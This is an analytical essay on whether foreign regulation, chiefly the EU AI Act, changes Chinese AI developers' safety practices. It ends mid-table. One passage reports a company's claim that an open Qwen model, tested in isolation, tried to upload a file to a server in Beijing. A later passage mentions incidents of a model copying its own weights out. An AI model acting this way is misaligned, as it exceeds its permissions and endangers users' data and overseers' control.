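# Foreign Market Access and Regulation as a Driver of Chinese AI Safety Practice

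## How Chinese AI models reach foreign users

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. Several Chinese companies develop such models and offer them to people and businesses abroad. Foreign governments attach conditions to some of that access through privacy law, the European Union's AI Act, and orders that keep an app off official devices. Foreign companies that buy or resell the models also set conditions. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes how Chinese developers handle safety, because "safety" covers several activities and a Chinese model can reach a user in Berlin or Seoul without that user dealing with the developer.

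### The developers

Seven companies matter most here.

- DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with a model named R1. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) launched on 10 September.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Its flagship since 16 November is Qwen4-Max, the subject of a report by Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
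- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Its newest version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale to programmers on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.
- Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, makes GLM. Subscribers to its coding service got GLM-5.4 on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
- MiniMax released its flagship M4 in early December, as reported in TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).
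- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seed models behind it.

The best of these models come close to the best American ones. Willison reported that on the day K3.1 Pro came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, and that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same model 93 days behind the leading closed systems.

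### Open weights and hosts

A model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers, so customers can use the models but not obtain copies of them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models privately and alter them.

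Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Many users therefore buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines but did not develop it.

A company might also give away its main product partly because hosts can run it. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Krywko's article that open weights let a developer use computing capacity that other firms have paid for. Moonshot can keep selling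 its own subscriptions while hosts sell the same model.

Release policy varies by model. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash for download under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Moonshot first sold K3.1 Pro through its own service and promised the weights by 4 November. Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November, sixteen days after the launch, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed but plans to release smaller versions of the series, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Qwen is still the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to Сизов (2026) in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.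 The Qwen model on a foreign company's server may therefore differ from the flagship whose safety measures Alibaba advertises.

### Four routes abroad

The simplest route is the developer's own app or website. Users' messages go to the developer's servers, and the developer holds both the conversations and the accounts. It can also change any part of the service, such as by retraining the model, adding a filter or a warning, or closing an account. A foreign regulator that objects has to deal with the developer itself, which may have no office or assets in the regulator's country. The regulator can often act more easily against the app's listing in a local app store.

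Programmers use the developer's application programming interface, or API, a paid connection through which their own software sends requests to the model. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on Kimi's API keeps its customers' accounts, while Moonshot receives the text of each request. Both companies can add safeguards, but only Moonshot can change the underlying model, and it can do that for every customer at once. DeepSeek showed this control in September, when it announced that all API requests for its older V4-Pro model would go to V4.1-Flash until a successor was ready. A regulator's nearest target is the local firm that built the chatbot, and pressure on that firm may or may not reach the developer.

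When a foreign host runs a Chinese model, users reach it through another company instead of directly through the developer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The figure covers every model that Fireworks runs, so it is weak evidence of how much of this use involves Chinese models.

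The host of a downloaded model receives the users' text, and the developer usually sees none of it. Safeguards trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights and come with the download. Filters on questions and answers and checks for suspicious accounts are part of the service around the model, so a host has to build its own or operate without them. The host can also retrain the model to make it stricter or looser. A regulator can approach the host as it would any other cloud company, but an order to the host does not bind a developer in China.

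Finally, a person or company can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The operator then holds all the data and decides which safeguards to keep. A developer such as DeepSeek can retire a model on its own API, but it cannot recall or repair downloaded copies.

Running a model locally does not resolve every concern about data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warns in Krywko's article that outsiders may not know what is in an open-weight model or whether it might "phone home" with their data. Model weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but a model that works as an agent, with permission to run commands, can attempt one. Stan reports that the AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This is one company's account of one model,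 and Cohere competes with Alibaba, Qwen's developer, but the claim matters because buyers run open models locally to keep their data on their own systems.

| Route | Who holds the user's data | Who can add or remove safeguards | Whom a foreign regulator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it has a presence or representative there; app stores |
| Developer's API | Developer, and the business that builds on the API | Developer; the business can add its own | Local business; developer as above |
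| Foreign host | Host, and any business that builds on its service | Host, including by retraining the model | Host and its local customers |
| Download | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Local operator; the site that offers the download |

The last column shows whom regulators can reach in practice, but the law may also place duties on a company that is harder to reach. Under the EU AI Act, a business that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model must tell people that they are talking to a machine. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), notes that the model's developer must still publish a summary of its training data. That duty is harder to enforce if the developer has no European office.

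### Four areas of safety practice

A developer's safety practice has four areas. The first is data protection and consumer warnings, which cover what happens to users' information and what the company tells them about the product. The second is documentation, which the developer publishes to explain how it built and tested a model. The third is how the model responds to users, including which requests it refuses. The fourth is assessing and controlling severe risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control of a model.

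Work in one area can leave the others unchanged. For example, a developer could rewrite its privacy policy and move European users' conversations to a server in Europe. A privacy regulator could count that as a real gain, but it would not change how the model answers a request for help with a nerve agent.

A developer can improve its documentation without changing the model, or release a new model before documenting it fully. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4, it promised system cards, which describe a model's testing and limits, along with the weights. Buyers may learn a lot from these cards. Zhipu, by contrast, released GLM-5.4 to subscribers before publishing a full technical introduction. Releasing weights does not amount to disclosure either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data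 required by the standard definition of open source.

A developer may train its chatbot to refuse more requests without changing its other safety practices. For example, it may never measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. If the weights are open, an operator can also train the refusals away.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example involving severe risks. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and reward. It then tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. These precautions do not affect where Moonshot stores conversations or what it discloses about its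 training data. The reduction was also modest, since the new model still outperformed its predecessor at the same kind of attack. The figures were Moonshot's own, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights were released.

The areas overlap. For example, removing hacking material from the training data is a way to control a severe risk, but it also changes how the model behaves when a user asks for an exploit. Severe-risk work is distinct because the developer looks for a dangerous ability, measures it, and lets the result affect what it releases.

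### Cause and coincidence

Other developers soon took steps like Moonshot's. Tencent limited the cybersecurity training data in Hy4 to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, as Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. Alibaba said it had kept material on finding and fixing software flaws in Qwen4-Max's training data but removed data that would strengthen attack skills. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The three announcements came within 24 days, and all three companies offer their models abroad.

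The foreign market is only one possible reason for Moonshot's and Alibaba's safety measures. According to InternetUA, in the week before Moonshot's launch China proposed export controls that would ban the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically. Сизов's report ties Alibaba's measures to a run of incidents that had raised concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) observed that fear of AI-powered hacking was rising generally, and the companies may have been responding to one another. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, but that statement does not show whether it had foreign customers, Chinese officials, or neither in mind.

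Foreign access counts as a cause only if the developer would otherwise have acted differently or later. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. At a minimum, the foreign demand must come before the change. A close match between what was demanded and what the developer did is stronger evidence. If a European regulator tells a developer to appoint a representative in the EU, and the developer appoints one there a month later and nowhere else, foreign pressure is the obvious explanation, because the developer would have little other reason to do it. If a developer removes hacking data from a model it offers everywhere while Chinese officials are drafting rules on the same subject, there are too many possible explanations to attribute the removal to foreign pressure.

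When a safety practice only loosely matches a foreign requirement, comparisons help show whether foreign market access led to it. If it did, developers with many foreign customers should change their practices more than developers with few, and a product sold abroad should differ from its Chinese version or change before it. If a developer drops a safeguard once a regulator closes its case, the regulator was probably part of the reason for the safeguard.

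Even when foreign regulation is proven to affect a developer's practice, the effect may be narrow. A regulator's order about an app can lead the developer to add a notice to the sign-up page without any change to the model's weights or to the hosts that run them. The developer can also withdraw the app from the country, but people there can still use the same model through an American host.

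## Theory: when market access changes a company's practice

A company that sells in many countries can follow each country's rules separately or follow the strictest rules everywhere. Many choose a single worldwide standard because one production process costs less to run than several. When the strictest rules come from the European Union, this is called the Brussels Effect, a term Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

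In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere although no law there requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Only the de facto effect would show that access to a foreign market had changed a Chinese developer's practice, because if Beijing copies a European rule, developers who follow it are obeying Chinese law.

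### The five conditions

Bradford argues that a government can set standards for the world only if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also apply to targets that cannot avoid them by moving elsewhere, and to products that companies cannot cheaply vary by region. Some of these conditions fit Chinese AI developers much better than others do.

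A foreign market has more influence on a company when it accounts for a larger share of the company's sales. Bradford gives the example of EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. The rules had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers with a strong European business adapted. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the world market at no less than 15%, which a company with customers everywhere would be reluctant to give up. But DeepSeek is strongest elsewhere. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, while its share in Western countries stayed low. These shares are a poor guide to income, because one paying European company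 may bring DeepSeek more money than thousands of free users. Still, DeepSeek's position looks closer to that of the American carmakers than to that of the Korean and Japanese ones.

Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Bradford stresses that a regulator must be able to keep offenders out of the market, but exclusion does not stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. Siegmann and Anderljung had doubts about enforcement even against easier targets. The European Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 people to enforce the draft AI Act. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's regulator under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, remained unresolved. The final Act puts the Commission's AI Office in charge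 of supervising general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. National staffing therefore matters less for model developers, but a fine is still hard to collect from a company with no European assets.

The EU's rules must also be stricter, at least on some points, than the others a company faces, or complying with them changes nothing. Chinese developers already answer to Chinese regulators, so European rules can change their practice only where Chinese rules are looser or missing. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to regulate its private technology companies more severely than the EU does in some respects, and noted that it had moved first to regulate recommendation algorithms.

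Bradford's condition that the targets of regulation cannot move rests on a contrast between consumers and capital. If the EU taxes financial trading, traders can move their business to another city, but European shoppers stay in Europe, so companies have to meet EU rules to sell to them. A chatbot's European users also stay in Europe, but a developer that releases open weights can leave the European market while its model remains available on foreign hosts. If Moonshot closed its European accounts, it would lose those customers' payments but not necessarily its European users, whom it might still value for its reputation or its influence on programmers.

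These conditions are enough to make a company comply inside the EU. Whether it also applies the European standard elsewhere depends on how much it costs to maintain a separate version.

### What a developer can split by region

Bradford calls a product non-divisible when a company cannot reasonably make different versions for different markets. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, it ended the deal worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when Google had trouble separating European data from the rest and changed its practices globally. Or it may be economic, as when Dow Chemical made all its production comply with the EU's chemicals law because separate product lines would have cost too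 much. By contrast, film distributors can easily sell DVDs with different region codes, and employers can give workers different holidays in different countries.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition is analytically the most important in the theory. She added that some companies could split their products but choose not to, because they want a uniform brand or do not want to tell customers elsewhere that they matter less than Europeans.

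Siegmann and Anderljung apply the idea to AI by asking where in the production process a company would have to "fork" its system into two versions. A late fork is cheap, as when Tesla used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driver-assistance feature in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork, such as collecting different training data, can mean building and maintaining two systems.

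The practices that a Chinese developer can vary by market at a late stage are mostly in the service around the model. The developer can write separate privacy terms for users in Europe, keep their conversations on European servers, show them a warning at sign-up, or run their questions through an extra filter. It mainly needs to identify which users are in Europe, and an IP address or app-store account is usually reliable enough for that.

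If a developer removes hacking material from the data before training, every version built on the resulting model starts without it. To offer a model with that material in China and one without it in Europe, the developer would have to train twice, or train once without the material and add it later for customers in China.

Trained-in refusals fall in between. Developers usually add them near the end of training by training the model further on examples of good answers, which costs far less than training from scratch. A developer that runs its own service could therefore keep a stricter variant for Europe. If it publishes the weights, it loses that option in practice, because anyone can copy the file even if the licence excludes European users. It then has to choose one set of refusals for every downloader or accept that people will pick the variant they prefer.

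Testing before release is hard to split by market for a different reason. Once a developer has tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, it knows the result wherever it sells the model. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that finds a fault while meeting EU requirements may feel compelled to fix it globally, since a court elsewhere could ask why it ignored a known problem. They also suggest that some companies might keep their products and risk teams separate to avoid this.

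A practice can also spread because extending it to other markets takes almost no extra work. Once a developer has written a technical document for European regulators, it can give the same document to customers in Brazil. Privacy controls have spread too. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the rights both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans.

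Chinese developers have one reason to split their products by market more readily than American developers do. Companies often run a separate product for China already, and Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a company with two versions can more cheaply confine a new requirement to one of them. An EU rule might therefore change a developer's whole international service but not its Chinese one.

### The 2022 forecast

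Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft and ChatGPT had not come out. They expected the strongest de facto effect for products such as medical devices, whose makers usually sell one version worldwide. They thought the draft's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. They expected only a weak effect from the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, because a company can add that notice for Europeans alone. They also thought bans would mostly not spread, since companies could keep the banned product out of Europe.

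The forecast for general-purpose models was that an effect was likely for some, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required changes early in training. The Act does cover them, but its requirement to publish a summary of training data does not by itself force such changes, because a developer can write the summary after training an unchanged model. The duties on severe risks could affect more of the development process.

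They thought an effect on China was less likely because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and those that did tended to have separate products there already, as ByteDance did with TikTok. The first reason is weaker now that Chinese developers sell models around the world.

Their doubts about China have nevertheless held up in DeepSeek's case, for a reason they did not foresee. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after it released R1, while Western authorities were investigating or restricting it. They conclude that DeepSeek grew by serving people outside those authorities' reach and treating Western markets as optional. The case shows that a Chinese developer can expand abroad without putting Europe first. But it covers one company in one year, and most of the European demands on DeepSeek concerned privacy,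 so it offers little evidence on whether the AI Act will change how developers test models.

### A worked example

In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company first decides whether staying in the EU market is worth the cost of compliance. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere.

Suppose a developer earns €50 million a year from selling European customers access to its model, after the cost of serving them. Complying with EU rules would cost €4 million a year. The developer thinks that if it ignores the rules, there is a 20% chance each year that a regulator will shut it out and cost it that year's European earnings. Ignoring the rules therefore has an expected cost of €10 million a year, so complying is cheaper. Ignoring them would be cheaper only if the chance of enforcement fell below 8%.

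If the developer stops selling access and only releases weights, European hosts still make money from the model, but the developer's own European income falls to €2 million a year, perhaps from support contracts. With the same 20% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is €0.4 million, a tenth of the €4 million that compliance would cost. Even certain enforcement would not make compliance worthwhile, because the developer would lose €2 million by not complying but save €4 million.

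| Invented figures, per year | Sells access | Only releases weights |
|---|---|---|
| European earnings at risk | €50 million | €2 million |
| Chance of enforcement | 20% | 20% |
| Expected loss from ignoring the rules | €10 million | €0.4 million |
| Cost of compliance | €4 million | €4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Comply | Ignore the rules |

The two cases have different results only because the revenue at risk differs. Regulators could make compliance worthwhile for the developer that only releases weights by threatening a fine they can collect or by requiring something cheaper. A collectable fine of €30 million would raise the expected loss to €6.4 million, more than the cost of compliance. EU law allows large fines, but threatening one may add little to the expected loss if the company has no assets or staff within reach. If the duty cost only €0.2 million, perhaps because it required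 one short document, the developer would comply even with €2 million at stake. Developers that earn little in Europe may therefore produce paperwork long before they change a model.

The developer that sells access now has to decide what to offer customers outside Europe. It should sell the European version worldwide if a second version would cost more than the lost sales and extra running costs of using the European one everywhere. Suppose those losses and costs would total €3 million a year. If the EU rule requires a filter, and keeping that filter for Europeans only costs €0.2 million, the developer will split its service. If the rule changes the training data, and a second training run would cost €30 million, the developer will give everyone the European version.

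Real developers have to guess most of these numbers, and they may value things the sum leaves out, such as their reputation with business customers or officials at home.

### What a real effect would look like

If foreign market access is changing safety practice, the form of the change should depend on how easily a developer can split the practice between markets.

| Practice | Can the developer keep a separate European version? | Expected sign of a market effect |
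|---|---|---|
| Privacy terms, warnings, app filters | Yes, cheaply | European users get the change soon after the demand, and the Chinese service stays the same |
| Documentation | Yes, but it has little reason to | All customers get a document with the contents that EU law requires |
| Trained-in refusals | Yes on its own service, but hardly with published weights | A stricter European variant, or new refusals in every downloadable copy |
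| Training data | Only with costly extra training | The next model changes everywhere, including in China |
| Testing before release | Hardly, since the results apply to every copy | New tests before the next release, with consequences in all markets |

Regional changes are the easiest to trace to a foreign regulator, because Chinese users serve as a comparison group. But they are the least informative about the model itself. If a developer alters its training data to satisfy the EU, the Chinese version changes too, leaving no comparison group. Any effect of market access on how developers control severe risks would therefore be the hardest to detect, and finding no difference between a developer's European and Chinese models would not rule it out.

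Timing can partly fill this gap. A developer can rewrite a privacy policy in a week, but a change to training data can appear only in a model it trains after learning of the demand. Comparing models within one company can also help, because a closed model it sells as a service should meet European requirements more fully than the open models it releases at the same time.

### Objections and replies

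Critics of the theory can point to DeepSeek as evidence that the EU has less leverage than Bradford supposes. Christakis and Raj argue that DeepSeek's first year tested and undercut the assumption that access to wealthy markets gives regulators enough power to compel compliance. Bradford's defenders can answer that she never claimed such power over every company. A firm with few European sales can ignore European rules, as the American carmakers did. This is a fair reply, but if every failure is explained by a missing condition, no evidence could count against the theory. A proper test would measure a developer's dependence on Europe before seeing whether it complied.

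DeepSeek also cooperated faster in South Korea than in Europe, although South Korea is a much smaller market. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. A regulator's leverage may therefore depend more on a credible threat of enforcement than on the size of the economy. This is compatible with Bradford's condition about regulatory capacity, but it counts against the view that the EU's wealth is sufficient.

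Developers can also serve other regions, and Bradford accepts that a company depends less on the EU when it can shift its sales elsewhere. Growth in downloads does not necessarily replace European income, since many of the new users may pay nothing. But a shortage of computing capacity makes this objection stronger than it would be for most exporters. A company with more demand than it can serve, as Moonshot had in July, can give up European customers and sell the same capacity to people on its waiting list, so it risks losing much less than its full European revenue. The objection would weaken if more countries adopted similar rules, because developers would have fewer unregulated markets to turn to. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such adoption especially likely among countries that trade heavily with the EU.

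Mei and Broyde (2025) make a different criticism in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accusing Bradford of treating compliance as approval. They note that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and changed its handling of data because refusing would have been expensive. In their view, such compliance gives European rules no rightful authority over people elsewhere.

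Bradford's account of the mechanism does not require companies to approve of the rules they follow. In 2014 she wrote that foreign companies would often prefer another rule, but that markets give them "involuntary incentives" to adjust. The criticism that she assumes approval is stronger against her later remark that technology companies want the public to associate them with the values in EU rules.

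European rules can change what developers do whether or not the rules have rightful authority, but a developer's motive for complying affects how far the change goes. A company that complies only to avoid a penalty has no reason to do more than the regulator can check. An official can read a privacy policy in an afternoon, but would have much more trouble finding out how thoroughly a laboratory in Hangzhou tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

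## Legal analysis: what the EU AI Act asks of a Chinese developer

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. All of them must document how they made the model, although developers of open-source models are exempt from some of this documentation. Only companies whose models have "systemic risk" must also test for severe risks and reduce them. A model usually reaches that level because of the amount of computation used to train it, so a Chinese developer's duties depend heavily on that amount.

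The Act leaves several terms vague, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them. The Commission bases its enforcement on this interpretation, but companies may disagree with it, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a model is on the EU market

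The duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The duties apply whether the company is based in China or the EU.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is low. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, which exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The small models that Chinese companies release alongside their flagships can therefore count as general-purpose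 too.

A developer can place a model on the market through an API, a chatbot website, a mobile app, a cloud service or an upload to a public download site. If DeepSeek uploads weights to a site that another company runs, DeepSeek is still the provider, not the site. A model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the work is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU.

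A host that later offers the same weights does not take over these duties just by running the model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Companies can train away a model's refusals with far less. A European host could therefore weaken a Chinese model's safeguards without the developer's involvement, sell the modified model, and normally owe none of a model provider's duties.

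A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a Chinese model into an office assistant and sells it in Germany. The Chinese developer is the provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer, unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. With that exclusion, the Singaporean company becomes the provider. One sentence in a licence can pass the duties to someone else, so a developer that earns little in Europe loses little by leaving. A developer that sells its own API to Europeans can't avoid the duties this way, because it has placed the model on the market itself.

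### Article 53: documentation, copyright and training data

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives providers four tasks:

- They write technical documentation covering how they trained and tested the model and how it performed. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it.
- They give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
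- They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they find and respect notices from rightsholders who do not want their work used for text and data mining.
- They publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A developer can keep the technical documentation private, so its absence from the developer's website does not show a violation. The summary is the easiest of the four to check from outside because it must be public. In its FAQ, the European Commission says the summary must appear by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on the developer's website and wherever the developer distributes the model.

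The template covers public and private datasets, data collected from websites, synthetic data, and data from users of the company's products. For website data, the developer names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer also describes how it removed illegal content. If it trains the model on more data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.

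A developer can complete the summary of its training data without changing its model, but following a copyright policy may mean collecting data differently. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act, has a chapter on copyright but none on the summary. Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues explain in *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* that companies that sign the copyright chapter agree not to get around paywalls or collect data from known piracy sites. They also agree to follow websites' instructions for crawlers, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and name a contact for complaints.

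The Code's transparency chapter requires much less work. Its form covers the model's design, size, licence, intended uses, training process, and computing and energy use. The recommended limit for most answers is 200 or 300 words. A developer that already publishes technical reports could complete most of the form from existing material.

### Article 54: a representative in Europe

Article 54 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers requests from the AI Office. The representative must give up the role if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Appointing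 a representative under the GDPR does not satisfy this duty, because the GDPR's requirement is separate.

The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but no assets from which to collect a fine. The representative's right to see documents may matter more. A professional representative that takes on a Chinese client has its own reasons to insist on seeing them, since it has to vouch for them to the AI Office.

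### What the open-source exemption removes

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, prepare the information for businesses, or appoint a representative. It must still cooperate with the Commission, have a copyright policy, and provide a training-content summary. The Commission's reason for the last two requirements is that publishing weights reveals little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

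To qualify as open source, a model must be free for anyone to obtain, use, change and pass on, and the developer must publish its architecture and information about its uses, abilities and limits, as well as the weights. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. Narrow restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which contains none of the disqualifying restrictions.

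A developer can sell an optional API alongside the free weights and keep the exemption, but the exemption does not apply if its paid service is the only way to reach the model. This affects Chinese companies that launch a model first and publish its weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent with Hy4. If either company offered its model to Europeans before publishing the weights, it needed the full documentation and a representative from the first day.

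The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Its main justification is that an open release already makes a model transparent. Published weights do let outsiders study a model, but they do not show whether the developer checked for dangerous abilities before release, and the developer cannot recall the model if someone finds such an ability later.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
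|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk testing and control, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Article 55: severe risks

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious harm to public health or security, for example. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* lists the four duties the article places on providers. A provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also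 assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, when it learns general abilities from a large body of data, and expects the developer to assess its risks from then until people stop using it. The developer must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

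Some of these requirements are difficult for a company that publishes its weights. Moonshot, for example, may not learn of an incident when an American company hosts its model. Guarding the weights against theft makes sense only until the company releases them. Testing before release therefore matters more than it does for a closed model, whose developer can still add a filter or shut off access later.

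The Code's safety and security chapter, which Kerr-Shaw and colleagues describe as the most detailed of the three, sets out procedures for meeting Article 55. Signatories write a safety framework, assign staff and money to managing risks, look for new risks throughout the model's life, and set up internal reporting. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point. The Commission warns that such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs only some chapters gets no benefit for the ones it leaves out. Any company may sign the safety chapter, even if its models pose no systemic risk.

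Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 lists questions that a chatbot must refuse. A developer that finds a risk may add refusals to reduce it, but it could also remove data from training, restrict access, or delay a release.

### Calculating the threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter works on every token, the Commission offers a shortcut:

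training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. About two are used to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the model.

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, is not dense. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. For such a model the sum should use the active parameters, because the others do no work on that token. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

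6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold, so the choice of parameter count determines whether the model appears to exceed it.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours to train V3. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that a similar chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 50% of it. With those figures, training V3 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about 50% higher than the first estimate, but both are below the threshold.

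Further training by the same developer counts towards the total. R1 is V3 with further training, so DeepSeek would have to add that training to V3's figure. On the first estimate, it would need another 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the original amount, to reach the threshold. Developers must also count the computation they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. However, if they train a model on a stronger model's answers, they need not count the computation used to train the stronger one, so a company can gain abilities from others' models that its total does not reflect.

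The Act's compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters, because training compute depends equally on model size and the amount of training data. Summaries of the Act sometimes put the threshold at about 70 billion parameters, which is right only for a model trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | Active parameters needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
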